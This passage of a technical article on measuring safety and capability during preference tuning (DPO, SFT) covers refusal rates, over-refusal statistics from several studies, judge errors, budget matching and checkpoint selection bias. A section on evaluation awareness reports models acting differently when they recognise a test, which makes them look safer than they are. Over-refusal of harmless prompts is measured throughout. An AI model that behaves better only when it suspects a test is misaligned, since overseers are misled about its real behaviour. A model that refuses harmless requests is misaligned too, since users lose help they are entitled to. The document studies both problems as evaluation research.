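$$\eta\; w_z\cdot(w_{y_w}-w_{y_l})$$

Whatever the two answers have in common cancels out of the difference. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the update contains almost nothing about being negative. It consists of whatever else separates the two words, and "Yes" may happen to have more of that than "No" does. (Training changes the answer vectors too, which this simple version leaves out.)

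Now take two refusals of a harmful request. One is long and apologetic, and the preferred one is short and plain. Suppose two qualities describe every answer, whether it refuses and how direct it is. Both answers refuse, so that quality cancels and training can only make the model more direct. The most direct answer of all is to give the user what they asked for. If training adds 2 to the score for each unit of directness, the probabilities change like this:

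| Answer | Directness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, apologetic refusal (worse) | −1 | 45% | 5% |
| Short, plain refusal (better) | 0 | 45% | 36% |
| Harmful compliance (not in the pair) | +1 | 10% | 59% |

The preferred refusal is now about seven times as probable as the other one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60, so training appears to be going well by that measure, but the model's refusal rate has also fallen, from 90% to 41%.

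Real models have thousands of such qualities rather than two, but the effect still occurs. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. The training pairs came from the model's own answers, and in many pairs both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They also developed a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Removing the pairs that were most similar by this measure largely fixed the problem.

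A falling probability for the preferred answers is therefore more worrying for refusals than for summaries. Most answers to a harmful request, other than refusals, comply in some way. In the example above, a pair that contrasted the plain refusal with the harmful answer would have made both refusals more likely and compliance less likely. The effect depends on which answers the pairs contrast, which a statement like "we included safety data" doesn't reveal.

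### Lower unsafe rates from more refusing

Training on pairs that rank a refusal above a harmful answer usually lowers the unsafe rate, but the model may learn to refuse too much. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on pairs of safe and harmful answers and measured three models before and after. The change was largest for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its unsafe rate on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell from 34.0% to zero, while the share of harmless questions it refused on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 34.8%.

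Over-refusal rose much less in the other two models, but they also ended up less safe. Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate fell from 50.3% to 17.0%, while its over-refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. Mistral-7B's unsafe rate fell from 39.6% to 16.4%, while its over-refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 4.8%. All three models were trained with the same loss and dataset, so these alone are not enough to predict how much over-refusal a developer will get.

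Yu and colleagues were testing a way to limit the damage. Their method, Safety Circuit Alignment, finds a small group of neurons that can produce refusals without the help of the rest and lets training change only those. As a control, they also let training change an equally small group of neurons chosen at random. For Qwen, the results after DPO were as follows:

| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | Unsafe rate, HarmBench | Over-refusal rate, XSTest |
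|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 34.0% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.0% | 34.8% |
| DPO on the refusal neurons | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| DPO on random neurons | 0.0% | 8.0% |

All the versions reach zero on HarmBench, but that doesn't show that they are equally safe. On the harmful prompts in XSTest, Yu and colleagues found an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get through) of 1.0% after ordinary DPO and 36.0% after DPO on the refusal neurons. Ordinary DPO causes far more needless refusals than the other versions, but those extra refusals came with some added safety on prompts that HarmBench doesn't cover.

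A model can refuse so often that it becomes useless. In the same study, one comparison method used SFT on a set of "safety neurons" and brought Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate on HarmBench to zero. But the model then refused 86.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and its score on a school mathematics test fell from 50% to 32%.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), a study of SFT, shows most clearly how the balance shifts during a run. The study trained five models that can work in Arabic and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. In one set of runs, 70% of the training examples were helpful answers and 30% were refusals. Each cell below gives the over-refusal rate, then the share of harmful prompts refused. The middle and last checkpoints fall at slightly different steps for different models.

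| Model | Checkpoint 50 | Middle checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 39.9% / 98.2% | 25.2% / 93.7% | 19.5% / 92.4% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 13.2% / 86.5% | 19.5% / 92.0% | 13.1% / 88.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.1% / 96.7% | 42.4% / 97.4% | 37.1% / 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.6% / 93.0% | 36.0% / 95.5% | 35.6% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% / 95.3% | 39.8% / 97.7% | 32.6% / 96.7% |

The refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts moved in the same direction in nine of the ten steps between consecutive checkpoints, so most of the apparent change in safety is a change in how readily the model refuses any prompt. A developer who chose each model's checkpoint by its refusal rate on harmful prompts would choose checkpoint 50 for ALLaM, which refuses two in five harmless prompts. The last checkpoint refuses half as many harmless prompts, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts is about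 six percentage points lower.

When the training data contained only refusals, three of the models refused over 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the two Qwen models did so within 30. At that point, the models also refused nearly all harmful prompts.

The last few points of harmful refusal also bring the largest increases in over-refusal. For each model, Zbib and colleagues looked for the tested version with the lowest over-refusal rate that still refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. When they raised the requirement to 95%, no version of Fanar met it, and over-refusal in the other models rose by 7.8 to 23.4 points.

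They then applied DPO to a selected SFT version of each model. Half of the pairs preferred a refusal to a harmful answer, and the other half preferred a helpful answer to a needless refusal. The results for four models are directly comparable:

| Model | Over-refusal rate, before and after DPO | Harmful prompts refused, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
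| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

With the same data and settings, three models refused fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, while Llama refused more of both. Whether this is an improvement for the Qwen models depends on how much a needless refusal matters compared with a failure to refuse a harmful request. ALLaM got worse, since it refused four points fewer harmful requests and hardly any fewer harmless ones. Someone who tested DPO only on Llama could conclude that it makes models more cautious, and someone who tested it only on Qwen could conclude the opposite.

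These results come from single runs, and repeating them might give very different numbers. In an earlier version of the experiment, Zbib and colleagues happened to train Llama twice on the same pairs, with the data file in a different order each time. The over-refusal rate was 29.5% in one run and 74.8% in the other. The software shuffled the data before training anyway, so the file order may not be the cause, and changing the training seed could make just as large a difference.

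A refusal rate is also only a rough guide to the unsafe rate. Zbib and colleagues had people read 44 answers that did not properly refuse a harmful prompt, and these readers judged 25 harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused answers or attempts to steer the user towards something safe.

### When a judge takes nonsense for harm

The unsafe rate can change during training because the judge stops working properly. The best evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, but the problem could also arise in preference tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models further on harmless data, such as school mathematics and science questions. They ran five epochs with several settings and tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts after every epoch. The judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta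 model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

The unsafe rate generally rose in the first and second epochs and then often came back down. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about where they had started. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started out fairly unsafe, finished safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ended up less safe on average. Accuracy on the training task kept rising in nearly every case and was generally highest after the last epoch. A study that stopped after one epoch would have reported that harmless training data damages safety, even though the same models might have shown little damage after five.

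Some of the swings in safety scores did not reflect real changes in safety. Two of the datasets taught the models to answer with a single letter or with yes or no, and the Qwen models began to answer harmful requests the same way. A reply of "B" gives no help with a crime, but Llama Guard labelled many such replies unsafe. A model's unsafe rate tended to rise as its answers became less coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard's scores wrongly counted a loss of ability as a loss of safety, which is one reason they want safety comparisons tied to a stated level of capability.

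Other judges can err in the opposite direction. Latif and colleagues raised the OLMo 3 Instruct model's sampling temperature, which made it pick less likely words more often. At the highest temperature, its answers became incoherent. SORRY-Bench's own judge classified none of them as fulfilling the harmful requests, which looks like perfect safety. The Claude judge's unsafe rates stayed higher than at normal temperatures.

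A preference-tuned model that has drifted far from its reference model can also start to produce poor text, which may raise or lower its unsafe rate depending on the judge. Reading a few dozen answers from each checkpoint is a quick way to catch this.

### Evaluation awareness

A safety score can become misleading, even if the judge grades every answer correctly, when the model behaves differently because it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental RL run. The paper also presents evidence that this awareness makes models less likely to act covertly against their instructions, so it can make a model look safer than it is.

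Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests when it doesn't recognise them as a test, and to 2% when it does. If it recognises 2% of the test prompts, its measured unsafe rate is $0.98\times10\% + 0.02\times2\% \approx 9.8\%$. If training raises recognition to 20.6% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to $0.794\times10\% + 0.206\times2\% \approx 8.4\%$. The later checkpoint appears safer, even though it gives harmful answers to real users' harmful requests as often as before.

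That run used RL, and the tests measured covert behaviour by models working on tasks, not answers to harmful questions. It is not known whether DPO has a similar effect. But prompts from well-known safety benchmarks are fairly easy to recognise, and a model that writes out its reasoning sometimes mentions that it may be in a test. A developer can count those mentions at each checkpoint and publish the count beside the unsafe rate. A fall in the unsafe rate is harder to interpret when a model answers directly, because there is no reasoning to search.

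## Setting the training and tuning budgets

Win rates and safety scores change throughout preference tuning, so two developers who want a fair comparison have to hold something equal between their runs. They can match the number of steps or preference pairs, the compute, the KL divergence from the reference model, or the capability the models reach. Matching one of these usually leaves the others unequal, and the choice can determine which method scores better. The developers also need to agree on how many hyperparameter settings each of them may try.

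### Steps and preference pairs

The number of pairs processed is the number of steps times the batch size. A run of 1,000 steps with 128 pairs per step processes 128,000 pairs, which could be 128,000 different pairs or two passes through 64,000. This is the easiest budget to check, because training logs include the step count and the batch size.

A comparison works best when the runs differ in only one respect. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open DPO datasets while holding all training parameters constant. One of them, TuluDPO, gave the highest average score for both a Llama and a Qwen model. Even in this design, runs on datasets of different sizes can't match in both epochs and steps. A fixed number of epochs gives the larger datasets more steps, and a fixed number of steps makes the model go through the smaller ones more often.

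When the methods differ, giving each the same number of training steps favours those that improve the model quickly, especially if the budget is small. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of optimisers, the algorithms that determine how each training step changes the weights. Muon did best in short language-model runs, but SOAP and Kron overtook it in longer ones.

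The right number of pairs also depends on the model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5 models on about 7,000 preference pairs, ordered from easy to difficult. The win rate peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A budget of two-thirds of the data would therefore suit the smaller model but stop the larger one too early.

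A step count can also leave out work done before the final run. Gao and colleagues propose Selective DPO, which trains only on the easier pairs. To find them, a developer first trains six extra models, each on half of the data, and checks which of the remaining pairs are hard for each model. Those six runs process as many pairs as three full epochs. On UltraFeedback, the final run uses half of the data, so it appears to take half as much training as one epoch of ordinary DPO, but the whole procedure processes three and a half times as many pairs as that epoch.

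### Compute

A budget measured in compute includes that extra work. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers.

Running text through a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. This takes about 4 FLOP, because it calculates gradients for both the weights and the signals that pass between layers. DPO also needs the reference model's probabilities for the same tokens, which takes another 2 FLOP if the reference model runs during training. The total is then about 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

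Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 100,000 pairs, each with two sequences of 500 tokens. One epoch processes $10^5\times2\times500=10^8$ tokens, so the compute is

$$8\times(8\times10^9)\times10^8 = 6.4\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second would need about 4.4 hours. The estimate leaves out some of the attention mechanism's computation, which is small for sequences this short. A developer who trains for several epochs can save a little computation by storing the reference model's probabilities from the first epoch, since they never change.

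On-policy methods, which train on answers the model generates, take more compute. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) built some datasets by having the model write six answers to each prompt. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. With the sizes above, six answers to each of 100,000 prompts come to $3\times10^8$ tokens. Generating them takes about $4.8\times10^{18}$ FLOP and scoring them takes the same amount, which raises the total from $6.4\times10^{18}$ to $1.6\times10^{19}$. RLHF needs similar extra compute, since it generates and scores new answers throughout training. Some RL methods, such as PPO, also train a second network to predict rewards, which adds about 6 FLOP per parameter per token if that network is as large as the model.

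Pan and colleagues also show how to use a compute budget as a control. Their method, Pre-DPO, runs DPO once, then starts again from the SFT model and uses the first run's result as the reference model. It needs two runs, so any gain could simply come from more training. To check this, they trained ordinary DPO for two epochs and compared the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Starting model | DPO, one epoch | DPO, two epochs | Pre-DPO |
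|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B after SFT | 10.5% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3% | 35.2% | 39.3% |

The second epoch of ordinary DPO made little difference, so extra training probably doesn't explain Pre-DPO's gain. The control would be stronger if the two-epoch runs had their own tuned settings, but Pan and colleagues list tuned settings only for one epoch.

Equal FLOP doesn't mean equal time or money. On-policy methods generate text during training, one token at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity idle, so they can take longer than their FLOP count suggests. Measuring hours makes the result depend on software quality. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, ranks training algorithms by how quickly they bring nine models to set target scores. In the 2026 results from Kasimbeg and colleagues, splitting the Muon algorithm's calculations more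 efficiently across GPUs raised its score from 0.38 to 0.42 without changing the algorithm or its settings. FLOP is therefore the better unit for comparing methods, and GPU-hours are more useful to someone paying for the run. Neither includes the cost of collecting human preferences, which can be the largest expense.

### KL divergence from the reference model

To estimate KL divergence, a developer has the tuned model answer a fixed set of prompts and averages the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the original model's for each answer. The estimate depends on the prompts and usually grows with answer length, because the differences add up over tokens. Both developers therefore need to use the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit. They can then compare the checkpoints closest to an agreed KL divergence.

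A KL divergence budget makes sense for methods that drift from the reference model at different speeds. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and IPO can drift very different distances even with the same $\beta$ and number of steps. Matching KL divergence shows which method gains more from the same amount of drift.

The comparison breaks down when the reference models differ. Suppose one developer's reference model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and another's refuses 50%, and tuning brings both to 99%. Counting only whether the model refuses, and treating all the prompts alike, the first model's KL divergence is

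$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.90}+0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.10}\approx0.07$$

and the second's is

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.50}+0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.50}\approx0.64$$

The tuned models refuse equally often, but the second has used nine times as much of its KL budget. If both developers had to stop at a KL of 0.07, the second model would refuse only about 69% of harmful prompts. Its method would then look worse, although the gap would come from the models' different starting points.

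An average KL divergence can also hide where the model has changed. If a developer measures it on everyday questions, the average may be small even for a model that no longer refuses most of the requests it once refused. Outsiders usually can't check the figure for a closed model, because they need the probabilities from both the tuned model and its reference.

### Capability reached

Developers with different base models can instead tie the comparison to capability, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise. The developers train each model to an agreed capability level and then compare unsafe rates and over-refusal rates. This shows how safe each model is once it is good enough to use.

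The developers have to agree on the test first. One option is a length-controlled win rate against a fixed opponent, preferably alongside a test with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so that a model can't reach the target through a more persuasive style alone. They also need a rule for runs that cross the target more than once, since win rates can rise and fall. A simple rule is to take the first checkpoint that reaches the target. If one starting model is already above the target, they need a higher one.

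The choice of target can strongly affect the ranking. When Kasimbeg and colleagues rescored AlgoPerf's 2026 results with every target relaxed by 12%, one version of Muon rose from sixth place to first. It had narrowly missed many of the original targets, and the scoring gave no credit for near misses. The scores changed more smoothly than the ranks. Two developers can avoid relying on a single target by comparing their models at several capability levels, such as win rates of 55%, 60% and 65%.

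### How the winner can change

Suppose method A's win rate is 62% after a quarter of an epoch, 60% after half and 55% at the end, while method B's is 54%, 58% and 61% at the same points. Suppose also that A uses twice as much compute per pair, and that A reaches a KL divergence of 12 after a quarter of an epoch, while B reaches that value only at the end of the epoch.

| What the developers hold equal | A | B | Winner |
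|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, at a quarter of an epoch | 62% | 54% | A |
| Pairs, at half an epoch | 60% | 58% | A |
| Pairs, at one epoch | 55% | 61% | B |
| Compute, enough for half an epoch of B | 62% | 58% | A |
| Compute, enough for one epoch of B | 60% | 61% | B |
| KL divergence of 12 | 62% | 61% | A |
| Nothing, with each method at its best checkpoint | 62% | 61% | A |

If the developers instead match the models on capability, with a target win rate of 58%, A reaches the target within a quarter of an epoch and B needs half an epoch. A uses twice as much compute per pair, so its total compute is no more than B's. The developers would then compare the unsafe rates of those two checkpoints, and either method could have the lower rate.

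Every row is accurate, so someone who picks the convention after seeing the results can support either method. Some of the one-point leads could also be noise.

It is best to plot the win rate, unsafe rate and over-refusal rate against preference pairs or compute for the whole run. A reader could then see that A learns quickly and over-optimises, while B learns more slowly and is still improving when the run ends. Someone with a small budget would choose A. Someone with the budget for a full epoch might also choose A and stop early, unless its early checkpoints are less safe.

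The points on the curve should come from separate runs where possible, since the learning-rate schedule puts intermediate checkpoints at a disadvantage. Runs of a quarter, a half and a full epoch take 1.75 epochs in total, or about $1.1\times10^{19}$ FLOP with the sizes above. Schedule-Free AdamW may reduce the compute needed. It doesn't need the run length to be set in advance, so its intermediate checkpoints should be easier to compare. It came first in AlgoPerf's 2026 results, although AlgoPerf's tasks don't include preference tuning.

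Fitting a formula to a few points is riskier. Kasimbeg and colleagues fit a power law to unfinished runs to estimate when each would reach its target, and extrapolate no further than twice the time budget. A power law levels off but never turns down, so one fitted to the first part of a DPO run would miss the later fall in the win rate.

### The number of settings tried

Even if two developers agree on every detail of a single run, their comparison is unfair if one tries two settings and the other tries fifty. The best of the fifty will usually score higher, partly because it is a better setting and partly because of luck.

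Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to adjust for this after the fact. Suppose a developer has tried $B$ randomly chosen settings and sorted their scores from worst to best, $v_{(1)}$ to $v_{(B)}$. The estimated best score from only $n$ trials is

$$\hat{V}_n=\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

One random draw from the $B$ scores has probability $i/B$ of being no better than $v_{(i)}$, so the probability that all $n$ draws are no better is $(i/B)^n$. Subtracting $((i-1)/B)^n$, the same probability for the next score down, gives the probability that $v_{(i)}$ is the best of the $n$, and the sum weights each score by that probability. This version of the formula comes from *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) and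 is clearer than the original. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) repeats the original derivation because one of the original's equations contains inaccuracies. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already derived the same quantity for continuous scores.

Suppose one developer tries five settings and gets win rates of 50%, 52%, 54%, 56% and 60%, while a rival tries two and gets a best of 57%. With equal tuning, the two methods look about the same, although the first developer's best result is three points higher. Weighting the first developer's win rates, from lowest to highest, by 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25 gives an estimated best of 56.3% for two trials.

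The weights can also show what happens to safety when developers choose settings by win rate. Suppose the same five settings have unsafe rates of 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 9%, so the settings with higher win rates are less safe. Applying the same weights to these rates gives the unsafe rate to expect from the winning setting:

| Settings tried | Estimated best win rate | Expected unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
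| 1 | 54.4% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 57.4% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 8.5% |

In this example, more tuning for win rate makes the chosen model less safe. A developer who tuned more could therefore report a higher unsafe rate than another developer who used the same method.

Changing the number of tuning trials can reverse a ranking. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 settings for each of two simple text classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. Few papers gave readers enough information to notice such a reversal. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, only 10% reported the number of trials.

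Dodge and colleagues point out that some conclusions are still possible when two tuning budgets differ. If the developer who tried fewer settings gets the better score, more tuning by that developer would not have changed the result. If the developer who tried more settings wins, the method or the tuning could be responsible. This reasoning works for tuning budgets because trying another setting can't lower the best score already found, but it doesn't extend to training budgets, since extra steps of DPO can make a model worse.

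The formula has a weakness that the table makes visible. For five trials it gives 58.5%, although the best of the five actual trials was 60%. It treats each trial as a fresh draw from the five scores, so it allows for the same setting coming up twice and the best one never coming up. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average and proposed an unbiased one, which draws without repeats:

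$$\hat{U}_n=\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{B}{n}$$

This gives 56.8% for two trials and 60% for five. In one simulation with 25 trials, the original formula picked the wrong one of two neural networks once $n$ reached 20. By $n=20$, the 95% confidence intervals that a common method put around the original estimate contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

In their 2021 reply, Dodge and colleagues accepted that the original estimate is biased but found that the unbiased one varies more between sets of trials. In their tests, the unbiased estimate had a larger typical error and more often picked the wrong model. They still recommend the original. The disagreement matters most when $n$ is close to $B$. With 100 trials, the estimates were very similar. Developers can avoid most of the problem by comparing models at a budget well below the number of trials they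 ran, and by publishing every trial's score so that readers can use either formula.

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent random draws. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the 198 candidates in the study by Mahadik and colleagues count as 18 trials, and the settings for those came from a planned grid, not random draws. Adjusting settings by hand after seeing each result also violates the assumption. A report should give the number of runs, the number of checkpoints per run and how the developer chose the settings.

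### Tuning rules from AlgoPerf and MLPerf

AlgoPerf sets its limits on tuning before the results are in. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) designed it, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, because the main evidence for a new optimiser usually comes from its inventors, who control the baselines and have an interest in the new method winning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes AlgoPerf's two sets of rules in its account of the first competition.

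Under external tuning, entrants declare a range for each hyperparameter and use the same ranges for every task. The organisers draw five settings from those ranges and count only the one that reaches the target fastest. They repeat this five times with different training seeds and take the median of the five fastest times, which limits the effect of one lucky run.

Under self-tuning, entrants get no separate tuning trials. They can submit one setting for all tasks, or an algorithm that adjusts itself during training, but any time it spends on tuning counts toward the time limit. The first competition gave these entries three times the normal limit. The winner never needed the extra time on the tasks it completed, and the 2026 rules cut the allowance to one and a half times the normal limit.

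The first competition also included altered versions of the tasks, such as ones with a different activation function. An entry that failed an altered version lost its score on the original, which discouraged entrants from fitting their algorithms too closely to the published tasks.

MLPerf Training, another MLCommons benchmark, compares hardware and software systems by how fast they train a given model to a given quality. Its closed division prescribes the model and optimiser and lists the hyperparameters that entrants may change. During the review period, entrants can borrow hyperparameters from a rival's submission, so a good system is less likely to lose because its owner tried fewer settings.

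Much of this could carry over to preference tuning. Two developers could publish their ranges for the learning rate and $\beta$, let a third party draw five settings for each method, and repeat the draw five times. For the 8-billion-parameter example above, this takes 25 runs per method and about 110 GPU-hours, plus the compute needed to evaluate the models. As in MLPerf, the developers could try each other's best settings before the final runs. They could also replace the altered tasks with a second base model or dataset, with no further tuning.

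Ranking methods by speed is less suitable. When a run takes a few GPU-hours, the quality of the model matters more than training speed. A method could also reach a target win rate quickly by making the model refuse less often, so a target for preference tuning would also need limits on the unsafe rate and over-refusal rate.

The tuning rules affect which method wins. For their 2026 report, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four optimisers and scored them by speed, extrapolating the runs that hadn't finished.

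| Optimiser | Hyperparameters tuned | Share of settings that failed | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon was the fastest when tuned separately for each task, but NAdamW was slightly ahead when one setting had to be used for all tasks. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the best expected score because almost any setting worked. Similarly, a developer choosing a preference-tuning method has to consider whether there will be time to retune it for each new model.

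### Methods designed for a different budget

A developer might object that a standard budget penalises methods designed for a different one. Dodge and colleagues partly agree, and doubt that any simple way to make a comparison fair exists. Giving two methods the same number of trials doesn't treat them equally if their hyperparameters differ. Researchers also know from years of experience which settings suit a popular method, and the number of trials doesn't account for that experience.

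Preference tuning has the same problem. Pan and colleagues searched seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and 12 hyperparameter combinations for SimPO, a related method with an extra hyperparameter. They then tried four learning rates for each method's two best settings, for a total of 15 DPO runs and 20 SimPO runs. The extra runs seem reasonable because SimPO has more to tune, but they also give it more chances at a lucky result. Pre-DPO needs a tuned DPO model before its own search begins, so its score may depend on about 30 runs.

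In AlgoPerf's 2026 results, one method, AdEMAMix, depended heavily on the length of the run. It adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to an ordinary optimiser and phases it in gradually. One entry phased it in over 500,000 steps, but AlgoPerf's tasks last between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the average was hardly used. That entry finished second, but it was in effect a well-tuned version of the older AdamW, so its rank reflects AdamW more than AdEMAMix. Another entry matched the phase-in to the length of each task and finished twelfth out of 13, although it did very well on language modelling.

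The objection is a good reason to test at more than one budget, and to let developers adjust settings such as learning-rate schedules when the run length changes. Each developer could name a preferred budget in advance, and both methods could then run at both budgets. In the earlier example, A would win by eight points at a quarter of an epoch, and B would win by six at a full epoch.

The objection doesn't justify failing to report how much data and tuning a method needs. If it needs four times as many pairs or 30 tuning runs to do well, anyone deciding whether to use it needs to know that. A developer who has tested a method only at the budget that suits it best can claim only that it is better at that budget, not in general.

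## How picking the best checkpoint inflates a score

Even with equal budgets, each developer has to pick one checkpoint to report. Publishing the best score of several creates selection bias. Every score includes some luck in the prompts, the sampled answers and the judge's labels, and the top-scoring checkpoint was probably luckier than most. The size of the bias depends on how many checkpoints the developer tested and how noisy the test was.

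### Ten equally safe checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints, and each has a true unsafe rate of 10%, meaning the rate it would show on an unlimited supply of harmful prompts. The developer tests each one on its own random sample of 400 prompts. A checkpoint gives 40 unsafe answers on average, but chance moves the count up or down. The standard error, which is the typical size of that chance movement, is

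$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{400}}=0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points, which is six answers.

Each checkpoint has about a 16% chance of scoring below 8.5%, which is one standard error under its true rate. The chance that at least one of the ten scores that low is about 82%.

The errors roughly follow a normal distribution, so standard tables give the size of the luckiest one. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the smallest averages −1.54. The lowest of the ten unsafe rates therefore averages

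$$10\%-1.54\times1.5\%\approx7.7\%$$

The developer would publish 7.7% for a model whose true rate is 10%, even with every answer labelled correctly. The last column below accounts for prompts that all the checkpoints share.

| Checkpoints tested | Expected largest of that many normal draws | Average lowest unsafe rate, separate prompts | Average lowest unsafe rate, errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
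| 1 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.2% | 8.3% |

Choosing among just a few checkpoints introduces most of the bias. Adding test prompts reduces it slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

In the example of developers A and B, A published 9% for its last checkpoint and B published 6%, the lowest score among its twenty checkpoints. If all of B's checkpoints also had a true rate of 9% and B tested each on a separate set of 400 prompts, its lowest score would average about 6.3%, so luck alone could produce nearly the whole gap.

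Win rates have the same problem, often with larger errors. If ten checkpoints each truly win half of their comparisons and each is tested on 256 prompts, the best score would be about 55%.

Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied this problem in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They looked at cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest, but their findings apply to any choice that optimises a score measured on a finite sample. They argue that low variance is at least as important in a selection score as being right on average. For example, a judge that adds three points to every checkpoint's unsafe rate still ranks the checkpoints correctly, while one that is right on average but erratic can put the wrong checkpoint first. The developer then gets a flattering score and may also release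 a worse model.

### Shared prompts make the bias smaller

Developers normally test every checkpoint on the same prompts, which makes the errors similar. If the 400 prompts happen to be easy, all ten unsafe rates come out low, and this has no effect on which is lowest. The error of checkpoint $k$ can be split into a shared part and its own part:

$$e_k=\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,c+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_k\right)$$

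Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints, $c$ is a standard normal draw shared by all checkpoints, and $u_k$ is a separate draw for each. The shared part averages zero and shifts every checkpoint equally, so only the separate part produces selection bias. The bias is therefore $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.8 this factor is 0.45, and the lowest of ten rates averages about 9.0% instead of 7.7%.

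A correlation of 0.8 means the checkpoints mostly fail on the same prompts. Of the 40 unsafe answers from one checkpoint, about 33 would be on prompts that a second checkpoint also answers unsafely. This much overlap seems plausible for neighbouring checkpoints of one run but too high for models from different settings or seeds. A developer who keeps the label for every prompt can calculate the correlation instead of guessing it.

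The published number still includes the shared error, though. In this example, that error has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a rival's model tested on other prompts could look better or worse because of the prompts alone.

### When choosing is still worthwhile

The checkpoints so far have been equally safe, so choosing among them achieved nothing. Real checkpoints differ, sometimes by a lot. For example, ALLaM's over-refusal rate roughly halved within one run, and it would be a mistake to pick at random between checkpoints that far apart.

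Suppose the true unsafe rates of the ten checkpoints are spread around 10% with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, and the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$. If both are normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

With the same 1.5-point error as before, the winner's published and true rates average:

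| Spread of true rates | Published rate of the winner | True rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 points | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| 2 points | 6.2% | 7.5% |
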